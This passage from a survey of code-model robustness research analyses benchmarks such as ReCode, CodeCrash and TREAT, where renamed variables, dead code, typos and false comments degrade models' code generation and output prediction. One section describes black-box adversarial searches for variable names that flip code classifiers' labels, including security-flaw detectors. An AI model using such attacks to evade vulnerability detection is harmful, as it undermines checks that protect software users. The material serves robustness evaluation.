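- Code syntax (6 kinds): inserting code that never runs, switching between `for` and `while` loops, swapping the two sides of a comparison, and three ways of renaming a variable.
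- Code format (6 kinds): extra blank lines, tabs for spaces, a long line split in two, and a docstring turned into comments.

Docstring changes do not alter any word that is also the name of a function, variable or type in the program. Without this rule, a random edit could turn `a[][]` into `[a][]`.

One docstring change imitates careless typing by replacing each character with a similar one 5% of the time. A HumanEval problem asks for the part of a positive number after the decimal point. With its opening explanation removed, the prompt reads:

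```python
def truncate_number(number: float) -> float:
    """Return the decimal part of the number.
    >>> truncate_number(3.5)
    0.5
    """
```

Asked to "Return the decimal part of the number", CodeGen-16B-mono correctly wrote `return number - int(number)`. With typos, the instruction became "Retuxn the decimal pert of the number", and the explanation before it contained several more. The model then wrote `return int(number) + (number - int(number))`, which adds the integer and decimal parts back together and returns 3.5 for 3.5. The worked example had no typos and still gave the answer as 0.5.

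To see a change to code, take an MBPP problem that asks for a function to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. The prompt already contains a loop that removes the first occurrence, and the model has to deal with the last. Slightly simplified, the loop is:

```python
for i in range(len(s)):
    if s[i] == ch:
        s = s[:i] + s[i+1:]
        break
```

The equivalent `while` loop is:

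```python
i = 0
while i < len(s):
    if s[i] == ch:
        s = s[:i] + s[i+1:]
        break
    i = i + 1
```

Wang and colleagues also print a version of this loop without the final line. Without that line, the loop never ends unless the first character matches, so the model would have to supply it. This change had a small effect on the scores, which suggests that such faults did little harm overall.

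Each random change has five versions, and the model writes one program for each. A problem counts as solved in a category only if the programs for all versions of all changes in that category pass the unit tests. In the docstring category, a problem can have as many as 38 different prompts, and it counts as unsolved if the program for any one of them fails.

### Results by category

CodeGen-16B-mono had the following scores before and after the changes:

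| Category | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5 → 12.8% | 40.7 → 16.3% |
| Function name | 30.5 → 21.3% | 40.7 → 27.9% |
| Code syntax | 54.9 → 15.9% | 57.1 → 3.8% |
| Code format | 54.9 → 35.4% | 57.1 → 40.3% |

Strict scoring accounts for a good part of these steep losses. On MBPP, CodeGen-16B-mono solved at least 38.4% of problems under each kind of function renaming, even with five versions to pass, but only 27.9% under all six kinds. Different kinds of renaming must therefore have caused failures on different problems, and someone who renames a function once would see a much lower failure rate than the one in the category score.

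Even so, harmless changes could lead to strange mistakes. The model correctly wrote a function called `remove_lowercase`, which keeps only the capital letters in a string. When the name became `removeLowercase`, the model wrote a function that converts the whole string to lower case.

In another problem, the function has to square some numbers in a list, cube others and leave the rest unchanged before adding them up. The prompt ended after the code for squares. When the prompt had a blank line at the end, CodeGen-16B-mono wrote the code for cubes and then the sum, but left out the case for unchanged numbers.

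### Dead code and the sensitivity to syntax

Syntax changes did the most damage on both benchmarks. Wang and colleagues conclude that code models are "most sensitive to syntax" and have a limited understanding of it. Across the nine models, the average Robust Drop for syntax was 73% on HumanEval and 96% on MBPP, compared with 61% and 75% for docstrings. (The published summary has slightly lower averages for syntax, 72.6% and 93.4%, which do not match the scores of the individual models.)

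The results for single changes make the conclusion look much too broad. CodeGen-16B-mono scored as follows when it had to pass all the versions of just one change:

| Syntax change | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 57.1% |
| Code that never runs | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Variable renamed with random letters and digits | 47.0% | 42.6% |
| Variable renamed `VAR_0` | 49.4% | 51.3% |
| Variable renamed by a language model | 51.8% | 51.1% |
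| Comparison swapped | 51.2% | 54.4% |
| `for` and `while` switched | 53.7% | 53.2% |

Inserting dead code, meaning code that never runs, causes nearly all of the drop in scores. For six of the nine models on HumanEval, the score for dead code alone equals the score for the whole category, so every problem these models still solved with dead code inserted, they also solved under each of the other five changes. Switching loops, by contrast, lowered CodeGen-16B-mono's total by a net two problems out of 164.

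One failure shows why dead code is so effective. The function has to convert a number to another base, and the prompt stops inside a `while` loop. The change added an inner loop that runs zero times:

```python
while x > 0:
    for _i_3 in range(0):
        return ret
```

CodeGen-16B-mono completed the original function correctly. After the insertion, it wrote only an empty line, so `x` never changed and the outer loop ran forever. Wang and colleagues suggest that the inserted `return` misled the model, and they note that dead code does the most harm when it comes right before the point where the model has to continue.

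A `return` statement usually comes at the end of a function, so a model that stops there is following a pattern that is nearly always right. Stopping is still a mistake when the `return` is inside a loop over `range(0)`, but this is a fairly unusual case. Programmers do leave unused code in unfinished functions, but they probably don't write many loops like this.

Other ways of comparing the categories also weaken the claim about syntax. If each kind of change counts equally, docstring changes lower CodeGen-16B-mono's HumanEval score by an average of 24%, and syntax changes lower it by 18%. On MBPP, syntax changes lower the score more than docstring changes do, by 25% compared with 20%, but the average for syntax falls to 11% if dead-code changes are excluded.

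The gap between syntax and docstring changes also depends on how many versions of each change are tested. Wang and colleagues ran CodeGen-16B-mono on HumanEval with one version of each change and sampled 100 programs per prompt. The Robust Drop was then 55.2% for syntax and 53.3% for docstrings, a difference of only 1.9 percentage points. The comparison is still uneven, because there are ten kinds of docstring change and only six of syntax.

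The strength of the changes is also arbitrary. On MBPP, CodeGen-16B-mono lost 4.8% of its score when the docstring was translated into German and back, and less than 2% when the tense was changed. It lost 34.6% with random capitals, as in "WriTe a fUnctiOn", and 42.7% with synonyms, though the synonym prompts probably include some invalid ones, such as the one with "chain" in place of "string". A benchmark with more changes of tense and fewer random capitals would have made the model look much less sensitive to docstring changes. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that these models were very bad at continuing a function after dead code.

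### Why MBPP was harder than HumanEval

The average Robust Drop was higher on MBPP than on HumanEval in all four categories. The difference was large for docstrings and syntax, but smaller for function names (47% on MBPP and 42% on HumanEval) and format (46% and 43%).

Coding style may play some part in the difficulty of MBPP, but it does not explain the main results. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to MBPP's more varied style, which includes some programs that indent lines with a single space. Unusual indentation should matter most when the format changes, yet format changes show the smallest difference between the benchmarks. For CodeGen-16B-mono, they caused a smaller drop on MBPP (29%) than on the other benchmark (36%), and swapping spaces for tabs had almost no effect.

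A more likely explanation for the syntax result is that dead code makes up more of the prompt in MBPP, whose solutions tend to be short. Consistent with this, code with dead code inserted scored 0.85 for structural similarity to the original on HumanEval but only 0.72 on MBPP. In short code, the inserted block is also more likely to end up directly before the point where the model starts writing.

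Length may matter for docstrings as well. MBPP usually describes a task in one sentence, while many HumanEval docstrings are longer. If a typo or a bad synonym damages the only word that names the operation, a longer description may still let the model infer it. CodeGen-16B-mono had about the same docstring drop on both benchmarks (58% and 60%), so most of the difference between the benchmarks comes from weaker models such as CodeGen-16B-multi, whose drop was 50% on HumanEval and 81% on MBPP.

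### Java, C++ and JavaScript

Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, repeated the test on versions of the HumanEval problems in Java, C++ and JavaScript. They translated the larger EvalPlus test collection into these languages, which raised the average number of tests per problem from about seven to more than 700. The new tests exposed errors in the benchmark's reference solutions, and the researchers had to correct between 30 and 50 of them in each language.

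They tested four older models from the InCoder and CodeGen families and two newer ones, Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, each with about seven billion parameters. The table shows the newer models' accuracy, averaged over the ten kinds of docstring change. In one column, a model must succeed on all five versions of a prompt, and in the other, on at least three.

| Model and language | Original prompts | All five versions | At least three of five |
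|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder, Java | 63% | 42% | 56% |
| Magicoder, C++ | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| Magicoder, JavaScript | 51% | 30% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, Java | 55% | 27% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, C++ | 57% | 38% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, JavaScript | 60% | 35% | 53% |

The losses in accuracy are large if a model must succeed on all five altered versions of a prompt, but modest if three are enough. For changes to function names, Magicoder's score on the three-out-of-five measure was within a point of its original accuracy in all three languages. The models therefore handled most of the altered prompts correctly but often failed on one or two out of five.

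Some of those failures had nothing to do with the alteration. Rabbi and colleagues describe their decoding as greedy, but they also report a temperature above zero and say that identical prompts produced varied programs. Changing a Java function name to the style of `get_positive` is deterministic, so all five versions are the same prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder's score on this change still fell from 55% to 32% when it had to succeed on all five. In *ReCode*, which did use greedy decoding, the corresponding change left CodeGen-16B-mono's MBPP score almost unchanged.

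Inserting dead code was again by far the most harmful syntax change. It lowered Magicoder's accuracy from 86% to 4% in Java, from 61% to 13% in C++ and from 74% to 9% in JavaScript. Qwen2.5-Coder did no better. The weakness therefore extends beyond Python and the models of 2022.

The Java result needs some caution, however. One JavaScript example inserts a loop that begins with `while (false)`, which a Java compiler rejects because the loop's body can never run. If the researchers inserted the same kind of loop into Java programs, some of the prompts had no correct completion.

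Rabbi and colleagues average each category's score over the kinds of change in it, so a single harmful change lowers the score less than in *ReCode*. For example, Magicoder averaged 57% across syntax changes in Java, although it scored only 4% when the change was dead code. On these averages, docstring changes caused a larger relative drop than syntax changes in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and language, which is further evidence against a general sensitivity to syntax.

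The researchers also rank Java as the most robust language and C++ as the most fragile. This ranking fits the older models' results on partly written code. However, those models solved only 9–20% of the C++ problems without changes, so their relative drops are based on few problems. The newer models do not follow the ranking. Qwen2.5-Coder lost 52% of its score under docstring changes in Java and 34% in C++, and Magicoder's drop from syntax changes was largest in Java.

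In a final experiment, Magicoder corrected the spelling and grammar of the altered docstrings before writing code from them. In JavaScript, this turned an average of 11.7% of samples from failures into successes and 4.6% from successes into failures, a net gain of about seven points. The net gain in Java and C++ was only about two points. Spelling correction cannot do much about a docstring that is grammatical but uses the wrong synonym, and it can introduce mistakes.

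### Several changes in the same prompt

All the scores so far come from prompts with one kind of change each, but a real request may combine a typo, an odd function name and a stray blank line. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Random Perturbation Attacks on LLMs for Code Generation*, tested such combinations on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Changes in case and whitespace could severely reduce performance on coding tasks. Combining changes from different categories was only slightly more harmful overall than making single changes, but considerably more harmful in some cases.

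If two changes each independently broke a random 10% of the tasks, together they should break about 19%. A total only slightly above 10% suggests that the same tasks tend to fail under either change. In *ReCode*, the six function-name changes instead caused failures spread over many different problems, but each change appeared in a separate prompt. A model that fails on one of those prompts might not fail on a prompt that combines all six changes.

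### Running the code and trying again

When a generated program fails its tests, a system can return the error to the language model and ask for another attempt. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* examines this approach with a system that translates C programs into Rust. The Rust compiler and an automatic code checker first look for errors in the model's translation. If they find none, the system runs the C and Rust programs on many generated inputs and compares their behaviour. The model receives any error message, or any input on which the programs differ, and revises its translation, with up to five attempts in all.

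The test set has 50 C files, 30 of them from unpublished automotive software that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Without feedback, GPT-4o mini had a pass@5 of 0.69 over independent runs of the whole system. One retry raised this to 0.78, and further retries only to 0.79. The first retry was similarly useful for newer reasoning models, including GPT-5 mini.

The researchers then made 51 kinds of change to the C code that should not affect its behaviour, including removing comments, renaming variables, inserting dead code, swapping loops and rewriting conditions. Without feedback, GPT-4o mini's average pass@5 on random sets of 20 altered versions was 0.01 lower than on the original code. With feedback, it was about the same as on the original. Retrying therefore recovered the small loss in accuracy, but its main benefit was correcting GPT-4o mini's mistakes on unaltered programs.

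These results differ sharply from those of *ReCode*, partly because the measures differ. Pass@5 requires only one success in five runs, while *ReCode* requires something close to success on every run. A model that succeeds half the time, independently on each run, will succeed at least once in five runs 97% of the time, but on all five only 3% of the time.

The tasks also differ because a C program specifies exactly what the Rust program should do, so the model does not need comments or helpful variable names. A docstring may be the only description of the function, so a damaged word can remove information the model has no other way to get. Dead code is also less likely to mislead the model in translation, because the model receives a complete program rather than a partial one to continue.

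Only one of the 51 changes stood out as difficult. It used a language model to move blocks of code into separate functions, which may have made the program's flow harder to follow.

When the researchers kept the best result for each file across 20 altered versions, pass@5 rose by up to 9% over the original code. Additional attempts alone would have produced some of this gain. The system can safely use varied translations because it checks each one against the C program. Without such a check, a user who receives several different programs would not know which to trust.

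A programmer who writes a docstring has no finished program to compare the generated code with, but a few worked examples can partly replace one. The faulty functions for the decimal part, the lower-case letters, the base conversion and the sum each fail at least one example in their own docstrings, so running those examples would have revealed all four errors. The model would still have had to produce the right function on a second attempt from the same altered prompt, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Rabbi and colleagues tested how often a second attempt succeeds.

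The models tested on altered inputs in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and their tasks were single functions or fairly short files. In a repository-level task, a model is given a bug description and must find and change the relevant code in a large project. A vague or misspelled description may do less harm there, because the model can read the surrounding code and run existing tests. It could also do more harm by leading the model to the wrong file. Existing tests may then still pass even though the reported bug remains, so the model would retry only if someone had written a test for that bug.

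## Understanding programs with changed names and misleading comments

Some code models take a finished program as input and answer a question about it. They predict what the program returns, summarise it in English, infer the types of its variables, or detect clones, which are pairs of programs that do the same thing. To test robustness on these tasks, researchers change the program itself. The following function is a lightly rewritten version of one in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that includes solutions people submitted to LeetCode, a site for programming practice:

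```python
def minimumCost(text):
    cost = 0
    n = len(text)
    for k in range(1, n):
        if text[k] != text[k - 1]:
            cost += min(k, n - k)
    return cost
```

For the string `0011` it returns 2, because neighbouring characters differ only in the middle, two places from either end. With generic names, the same function reads:

```python
def f(Var_1):
    Var_2 = 0
    Var_3 = len(Var_1)
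    for Var_4 in range(1, Var_3):
        if Var_1[Var_4] != Var_1[Var_4 - 1]:
            Var_2 += min(Var_4, Var_3 - Var_4)
    return Var_2
```

Python uses a variable's name only to connect the place that sets the value with the places that use it, so renaming a variable doesn't change the program's result if the programmer changes the name everywhere and avoids names already taken. A language model processes names as text, and in its training data a name like `minimumCost` tends to appear with certain kinds of calculation. This association helps when names describe what the code does, but if the model's answer depends partly on a name, a new name can change the answer.

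Renaming does not change the correct output, the types of the variables or whether two programs are clones, so a different predicted output is wrong. Summaries are harder to judge. The renamed function still adds up the same numbers, but nothing in it indicates that they are costs, so a vaguer summary may be a reasonable response to the lost information.

### Searching for harmful names

Much of the older work attacked classifiers, which return a label and a confidence score. The attacker starts with a program that the classifier labels correctly, proposes new names for a variable, and submits each version to the model. The attacker keeps the name that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, then moves to the next variable. This continues until the label changes or no variables remain. The attacker needs only black-box access that includes the confidence score.

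Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that two functions are clones. Renaming `total` to `result` lowers its confidence to 80%, and renaming it to `buffer` lowers it to 55%, so the attacker keeps `buffer`. Renaming a second variable then lowers the confidence to 40%, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. A search can combine changes that would not be enough individually, so it finds failures that a single random renaming would miss.

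In 2020, Huangzhao Zhang and others published an attack that proposes names at random and tends to accept those that lower the model's confidence. The attack in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* looks for names that fit the surrounding code. It fooled CodeBERT, a model now long outdated, on more than half of the programs that CodeBERT had originally classified correctly. In *CodeAttack* (2022), Jha and Reddy extended this kind of search to models that translate, repair or summarise code. Similar searches can also fool classifiers that look for security flaws.

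An arbitrary name like `VAR_0` mostly removes information, while a natural name can suggest something false about the program. Arbitrary names can do more harm when no one searches for names that cause failures. In the *ReCode* tests, random letters and digits lowered CodeGen-16B-mono's scores more than names proposed by a language model did. The attacks on CodeBERT show that natural names can cause many failures if the attacker uses the model to choose them. These failures are more worrying in practice because a programmer could plausibly have chosen the same names.

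### How CodeCrash changes programs

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models on 1,279 questions about Python programs, using changes prepared in advance instead of a search, which produces different test programs for each model. Of the questions, 800 come from CRUXEval, a set of short functions written by the model Code Llama and all named `f`. The other 479 come from LiveCodeBench and use 85 LeetCode solutions. In the main task, output prediction, the model receives a function and an input and has to state what the function returns.

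Three of the changes affect the program's structure:

- Renaming replaces the names of functions and variables with `f`, `Var_1` and so on.
- Rewritten conditions express the same test awkwardly, so that `a != b` may become `(lambda: a != b)()`.
- Useless code includes branches that never run, functions that would loop forever if anything called them, and global variables with the same names as local ones.

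A fourth version of each program combines all three. Three further changes add false text:

- False comments appear throughout the program, such as one stating that a variable "is initialized but never populated".
- Misleading print statements display similar messages when the program runs.
- False hints are comments beside the function's definition or return statement that make a plausible but wrong claim about the result.

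GPT-4o wrote the false messages, and the researchers checked that they were wrong. They also ran each changed program on its input to confirm that it still worked. Testing one input is enough for output prediction because the question concerns only that input, though it would be a weak check of a general-purpose transformation.

### Losses by type of change

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CODECRASH*, an earlier version of the same paper, give detailed results for each model. When the models answered directly, without writing out any reasoning, they averaged 59% on the original CRUXEval programs and 54% on those from LiveCodeBench. Their average losses, in percentage points, were as follows:

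| Change | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 2.4 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Rewritten conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Useless code | 8.0 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| All three structural changes | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.0 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| Misleading print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| False hints | 7.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 |

Renaming did little harm on CRUXEval, where the function names were already uninformative. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 16.8 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 16.4. A name like `minimumCost` describes the calculation, but it may also identify a LeetCode problem from the model's training data, so part of this loss could come from the model no longer recognising the problem.

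Useless code had the opposite pattern, with a smaller loss on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval. Lam and colleagues attribute this to LiveCodeBench's meaningful names, which remained when they added only useless code. Program length may also matter, since the same amount of useless code makes up more of a short CRUXEval function. Program length also seemed likely to explain the damage that dead code did on MBPP.

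The structural changes seem to have acted mostly independently, although the paper describes them as compounding one another. The three separate losses add up to 12.7 points, slightly less than the 14.0 points lost when the changes were combined.

Models differ greatly in how they respond to false text, which is lost when their results are averaged. On LiveCodeBench, false comments lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 7.1 points, from 73.8% to 66.7%, while false hints lowered it by 32.1 points. False comments lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by 34.2 points, from 66.0% to 31.7%, while false hints lowered it by only 12.9 points. Testing only one of these changes would have made one model look far more robust than the other.

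### Step-by-step reasoning

The models then answered the same questions with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before the answer. For output prediction, this lets the model work through the program line by line and record the value of each variable. The table shows results for some of the models. The average loss is a weighted average of the losses relative to original accuracy, with half the weight on the combined structural change, a quarter on false hints, and an eighth each on false comments and print statements.

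| Model | Original accuracy, direct | Average loss, direct | Original accuracy, step by step | Average loss, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 18.1% | 91.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.4% | 19.7% | 86.0% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.4% | 30.9% | 89.1% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.7% | 17.9% | 75.2% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 20.8% | 89.5% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.7% | 15.5% | 78.4% | 11.8% |
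| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.1% | 23.2% | 82.8% | 10.6% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash was the only one of the 17 models whose average loss increased. The average across all models fell from 23.2% to 13.7% (13.8% in the later version of the paper). The choice of weights hardly affects these averages, since equal weights give 23.0% and 13.8%.

For GPT-4o, the improvement must include a real gain in robust accuracy. A relative loss cannot exceed the share of correct answers the model loses, so GPT-4o kept at most 82% of its correct answers when it answered directly. With step-by-step reasoning, it got only 8.2% of the original questions wrong, so few wrong answers could become right after a change and offset the losses. It must therefore have kept at least 87% of its correct answers.

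Step-by-step reasoning helped most against false hints, reducing the average loss from 19.7% to 6.2%. Once a model has worked out the result, it can use it to reject a comment that gives a different one. Reasoning helped least against misleading print statements, where the loss fell only from 23.6% to 19.6%. Lam and colleagues found that models usually included these statements in their reasoning. Python runs print statements, so they belong in a step-by-step account of a program, but the messages they display can be false.

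### Reasoning models and very long answers

Reasoning models, trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering, were far more accurate on the original programs. The next table gives LiveCodeBench results for three of them, with o3-mini at two reasoning-effort settings. Losses are in percentage points, and the last column shows the average reasoning length in tokens (word fragments).

| Model | Original accuracy | Structural changes | False comments | False hints | Tokens, original → false hints |
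|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 0.6 | 12.3 | 19.6 | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | 0.2 | 5.6 | 28.4 | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 0.2 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1,518 → 3,713 |

These models could follow the altered programs almost perfectly, even with all three structural changes at once. False hints made all of them write more, but hardly affected the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. For o3-mini, high reasoning effort reduced the drop in accuracy from false comments but increased the drop from false hints, so longer reasoning does not reliably protect a model from false text.

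Some of o3-mini's answers reached the limit of 20,000 tokens, so it may have been cut off before it could correct itself. These cutoffs cannot explain the whole loss at high effort. The answers there averaged 3,767 tokens, so at most 19% of them can have reached the limit, but o3-mini got more than 28% of the questions wrong.

With false hints, QwQ-32B sometimes failed to stop, writing more than 32,000 tokens on 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions. In a case shown in slides by Lam and colleagues, it computed the correct answer, −1, then reached a comment that gave the answer as 12. It tried to find a reading of the program that would produce 12, rechecked its calculation, and could not reconcile the two. In one of these very long answers, the model eventually wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

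Lam and colleagues call this "Reasoning Collapse". In the answer they analysed most closely, the cumulative number of words such as "hmm", "wait" and "perhaps" grew almost exactly with the square of the answer's length. They interpret this as a growing loss of confidence, but it may also be an ordinary repetition loop that began with the false hint. A word count from one answer is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

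Such collapses were rare. With false hints, QwQ-32B answered about five fewer of the 479 questions correctly, and the four runaway answers could account for most of that drop. The more common effect was longer computing time, because the average answer more than doubled in length.

### Later models in TREAT

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, applied four of these changes to new programs from two other sites, GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank. They tested 16 models, seven of which reasoned before answering, while the other nine answered directly. Judging by the published percentages, the test had 208 questions, so one question is worth about half a point. The table shows relative changes in accuracy for nine of the models:

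| Model | Original accuracy | Structural changes | False comments | Misleading prints | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With reasoning** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | +0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | −1.0% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | −1.5% | −2.5% | −1.5% | −5.9% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% | −0.5% | −13.6% | −1.5% | −6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7% | −8.6% | −2.5% | −7.1% | −7.6% |
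| Qwen3-235B | 97.6% | −2.5% | −27.6% | −10.8% | −8.4% |
| **Direct answers** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.6% | −7.9% | −7.9% | −7.3% | −3.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.8% | −12.8% | −30.5% | −27.4% | −20.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.6% | −21.2% | −31.1% | −27.2% | −33.8% |

Gao and colleagues report an average loss of 14.1% and conclude that current models have "severe robustness issues" on coding tasks. The seven models that reasoned lost an average of 4.6% and the nine that answered directly lost 21.5%, so the overall average does not describe either group well. GPT-5 lost nothing on average, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all the models declined substantially.

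The results also suggest that *CodeCrash* somewhat overstated DeepSeek-R1's resistance to false hints. With false hints, the model lost 5.9% of its correct answers here, but less than a point on LiveCodeBench. Both the programs and the hints were different, so resistance on one set of questions does not guarantee resistance on another.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so well on these short programs that the test is hardly useful for comparing stronger models. Their scores do not measure how a misleading comment would affect them in a large project, where working out what a function returns may require reading many files.

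### Following the program and relying on false text

The structural changes mostly test whether a model can follow the program's calculation, since they contain no false statements. False comments and hints also test whether the model relies on text that the program contradicts.

Some reasoning models handled structural changes well but were often misled by false comments. Qwen3-235B lost only 2.5% with structural changes but 27.6% with false comments, and o4-mini and o3-mini showed the same pattern. These models could follow complicated code, so false text must have caused most of their other errors. Claude Sonnet 4 lost more with structural changes than with false comments, so following the code was the larger problem for it in that comparison.

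The direct answers are harder to interpret because a model that has to answer immediately often cannot carry out the whole calculation, so a hint about the result may be the best evidence it has. False hints lowered GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench by 17.2 points when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, it scored 94.4% without the hints and 94.8% with them. It therefore seems to have relied on the hints largely because it had not worked out the answer.

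DeepSeek-V3 continued to rely on false comments even when it reasoned, and its accuracy on the same questions fell from 92.1% to 70.2%. These comments make false claims about individual steps, such as whether a variable matters, and can mislead the model before it finishes the calculation. They do not give a wrong final result that the model could compare with its own.

The benchmark has no version with true or irrelevant comments of the same length as the misleading ones. Such a version would show how much of the loss comes from the extra text and how much comes from the text being false. For the hints, an even more direct test would be to count the wrong answers that match the hinted value.

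False comments can also raise a model's score without improving its understanding. In input prediction, Lam and colleagues gave models a function and its output and asked for any input that would produce that output. When the models answered directly, structural changes lowered accuracy by an average of 26.6% and false hints lowered it by 20.0%, but false comments raised it by 4.2%. A comment that wrongly describes part of a program as irrelevant can lead a model to choose a simple input that avoids that part, which may happen to be correct.

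### Whether a false comment is a fair test

A drop in accuracy caused by false comments may not measure robustness in the same sense as one caused by reworded questions, because rewording preserves a question's information while a false comment adds information that conflicts with the program. A programmer who notices the conflict may reasonably suspect that the comment describes the intended behaviour and the code contains a bug. If the task is to repair or summarise the program, considering the comment may be right.

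The test is still valid for output prediction, because the task is to predict what the program returns and Python ignores comments. Print statements are a less clear case because they change what the program displays, but not what it returns.

Lam and colleagues also tested whether false comments lowered accuracy only because models had no instructions on how to treat them. Telling models to ignore comments and other text that was not code made almost no difference when they answered directly. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on LiveCodeBench with false comments rose from 39.7% to 41.8%, still far below its 67.8% on the original programs. With step-by-step reasoning, the instruction raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%, recovering about half of the loss. The lack of instructions may therefore explain part of the effect, but the comments still lowered accuracy when the model was told to ignore them.

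The objection is stronger against averages that combine all the changes. Gao and colleagues describe their four changes as preserving the program's meaning. This is true of the returned value, but their average combines sensitivity to the form of the code with reliance on false statements. The structural results matter more to a team that wants a model to read messy but accurately commented code, while a team with many outdated comments has reason to care about both the structural results and those for false statements.

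The benchmark's main tests also insert a false comment at every eligible place, making such comments much denser than they probably are in ordinary code. When Lam and colleagues varied the density on CRUXEval, the Qwen models generally became less accurate as the number of comments rose, and QwQ-32B's average reasoning grew from 1,391 to 1,814 tokens. An occasional outdated comment would presumably do less harm than the main tests suggest, unless it makes a false claim about the program's result, as the hints that misled o3-mini did.

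## Whether more accurate models are more robust

In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both very accurate and very robust. Qwen3-235B was almost as accurate, but false comments often led it to wrong answers. Since individual models can support either answer, it is more informative to check whether all the models on one test rank in a similar order by accuracy and by robustness.

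Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, measures this agreement. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ models without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such correlations, so the ones below for their benchmarks are original calculations from the published tables.

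### Seven text-to-SQL parsers

Chang and colleagues report execution accuracy for seven parsers, averaged over the 17 test sets of their benchmark. The last column below is accuracy after the changes divided by accuracy before them. This ratio differs slightly from robust accuracy because it also counts questions that a parser got right only after a change.

| Parser | Before | After | Fraction kept |
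|---|---|---|---|
| PICARD | 76.6% | 65.9% | 86.0% |
| SmBoP | 75.7% | 60.8% | 80.3% |
| T5-3B with value matching | 71.3% | 59.9% | 84.0% |
| RAT-SQL | 69.9% | 51.2% | 73.2% |
| T5-3B | 69.2% | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| T5-Large | 64.2% | 52.4% | 81.6% |
| T5-Base | 54.3% | 40.6% | 74.8% |

The parsers rank in almost the same order by accuracy before and after the changes. RAT-SQL falls two places, while T5-3B and T5-Large each rise by one, so the squared rank differences add up to 6 and Spearman's $\rho$ is about 0.89. The correlation between accuracy before the changes and the fraction kept is weaker, with squared rank differences that add up to 28 and a $\rho$ of 0.50.

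RAT-SQL is the clearest exception to the idea that more accurate models are more robust. It was 5.7 points more accurate than T5-Large on the original data but 1.2 points less accurate on the perturbed data. SmBoP's lead over the version of T5-3B that uses value matching also shrank, from 4.4 points to 0.9.

Five of the 17 sets change the meaning of the question, but leaving them out does not alter either correlation. The correlation between accuracy and the fraction kept depends more on the type of change. It is 0.89 on the three sets that change the database but only 0.36 on the nine that reword the question. SmBoP accounts for much of this difference. It was the most accurate parser on the original versions of the reworded questions, but only RAT-SQL and T5-Base kept a smaller fraction of their scores.

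### Nine code generators

The next table shows the HumanEval docstring results from *ReCode*, which requires a model to handle every altered version of a prompt. The fraction kept is one minus Robust Drop. A higher Robust Relative means more outcomes changed, so the model is less stable.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Robust Pass | Fraction kept | Robust Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 30.5% | 12.8% | 42.0% | 35.4% |
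| CodeGen-6B-mono | 26.2% | 10.4% | 39.5% | 27.4% |
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 23.2% | 12.2% | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| CodeGen-16B-multi | 19.5% | 9.8% | 50.0% | 18.9% |
| CodeGen-6B-multi | 19.5% | 7.3% | 37.5% | 18.9% |
| InCoder-6B | 15.2% | 6.7% | 44.0% | 15.9% |
| CodeGen-2B-multi | 14.0% | 4.9% | 34.7% | 14.6% |
| GPT-J | 12.2% | 3.7% | 30.0% | 11.0% |
| InCoder-1B | 10.4% | 2.4% | 23.5% | 14.6% |

Standard accuracy correlates at about 0.98 with Robust Pass, 0.67 with the fraction kept and 0.97 with Robust Relative. On the same prompts, the more accurate models therefore look much more robust by Robust Pass, somewhat more robust by the fraction kept and much less robust by Robust Relative. Wang and colleagues warn that a high Robust Pass does not necessarily come with a low Robust Drop or Robust Relative.

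### How much of this is mechanical

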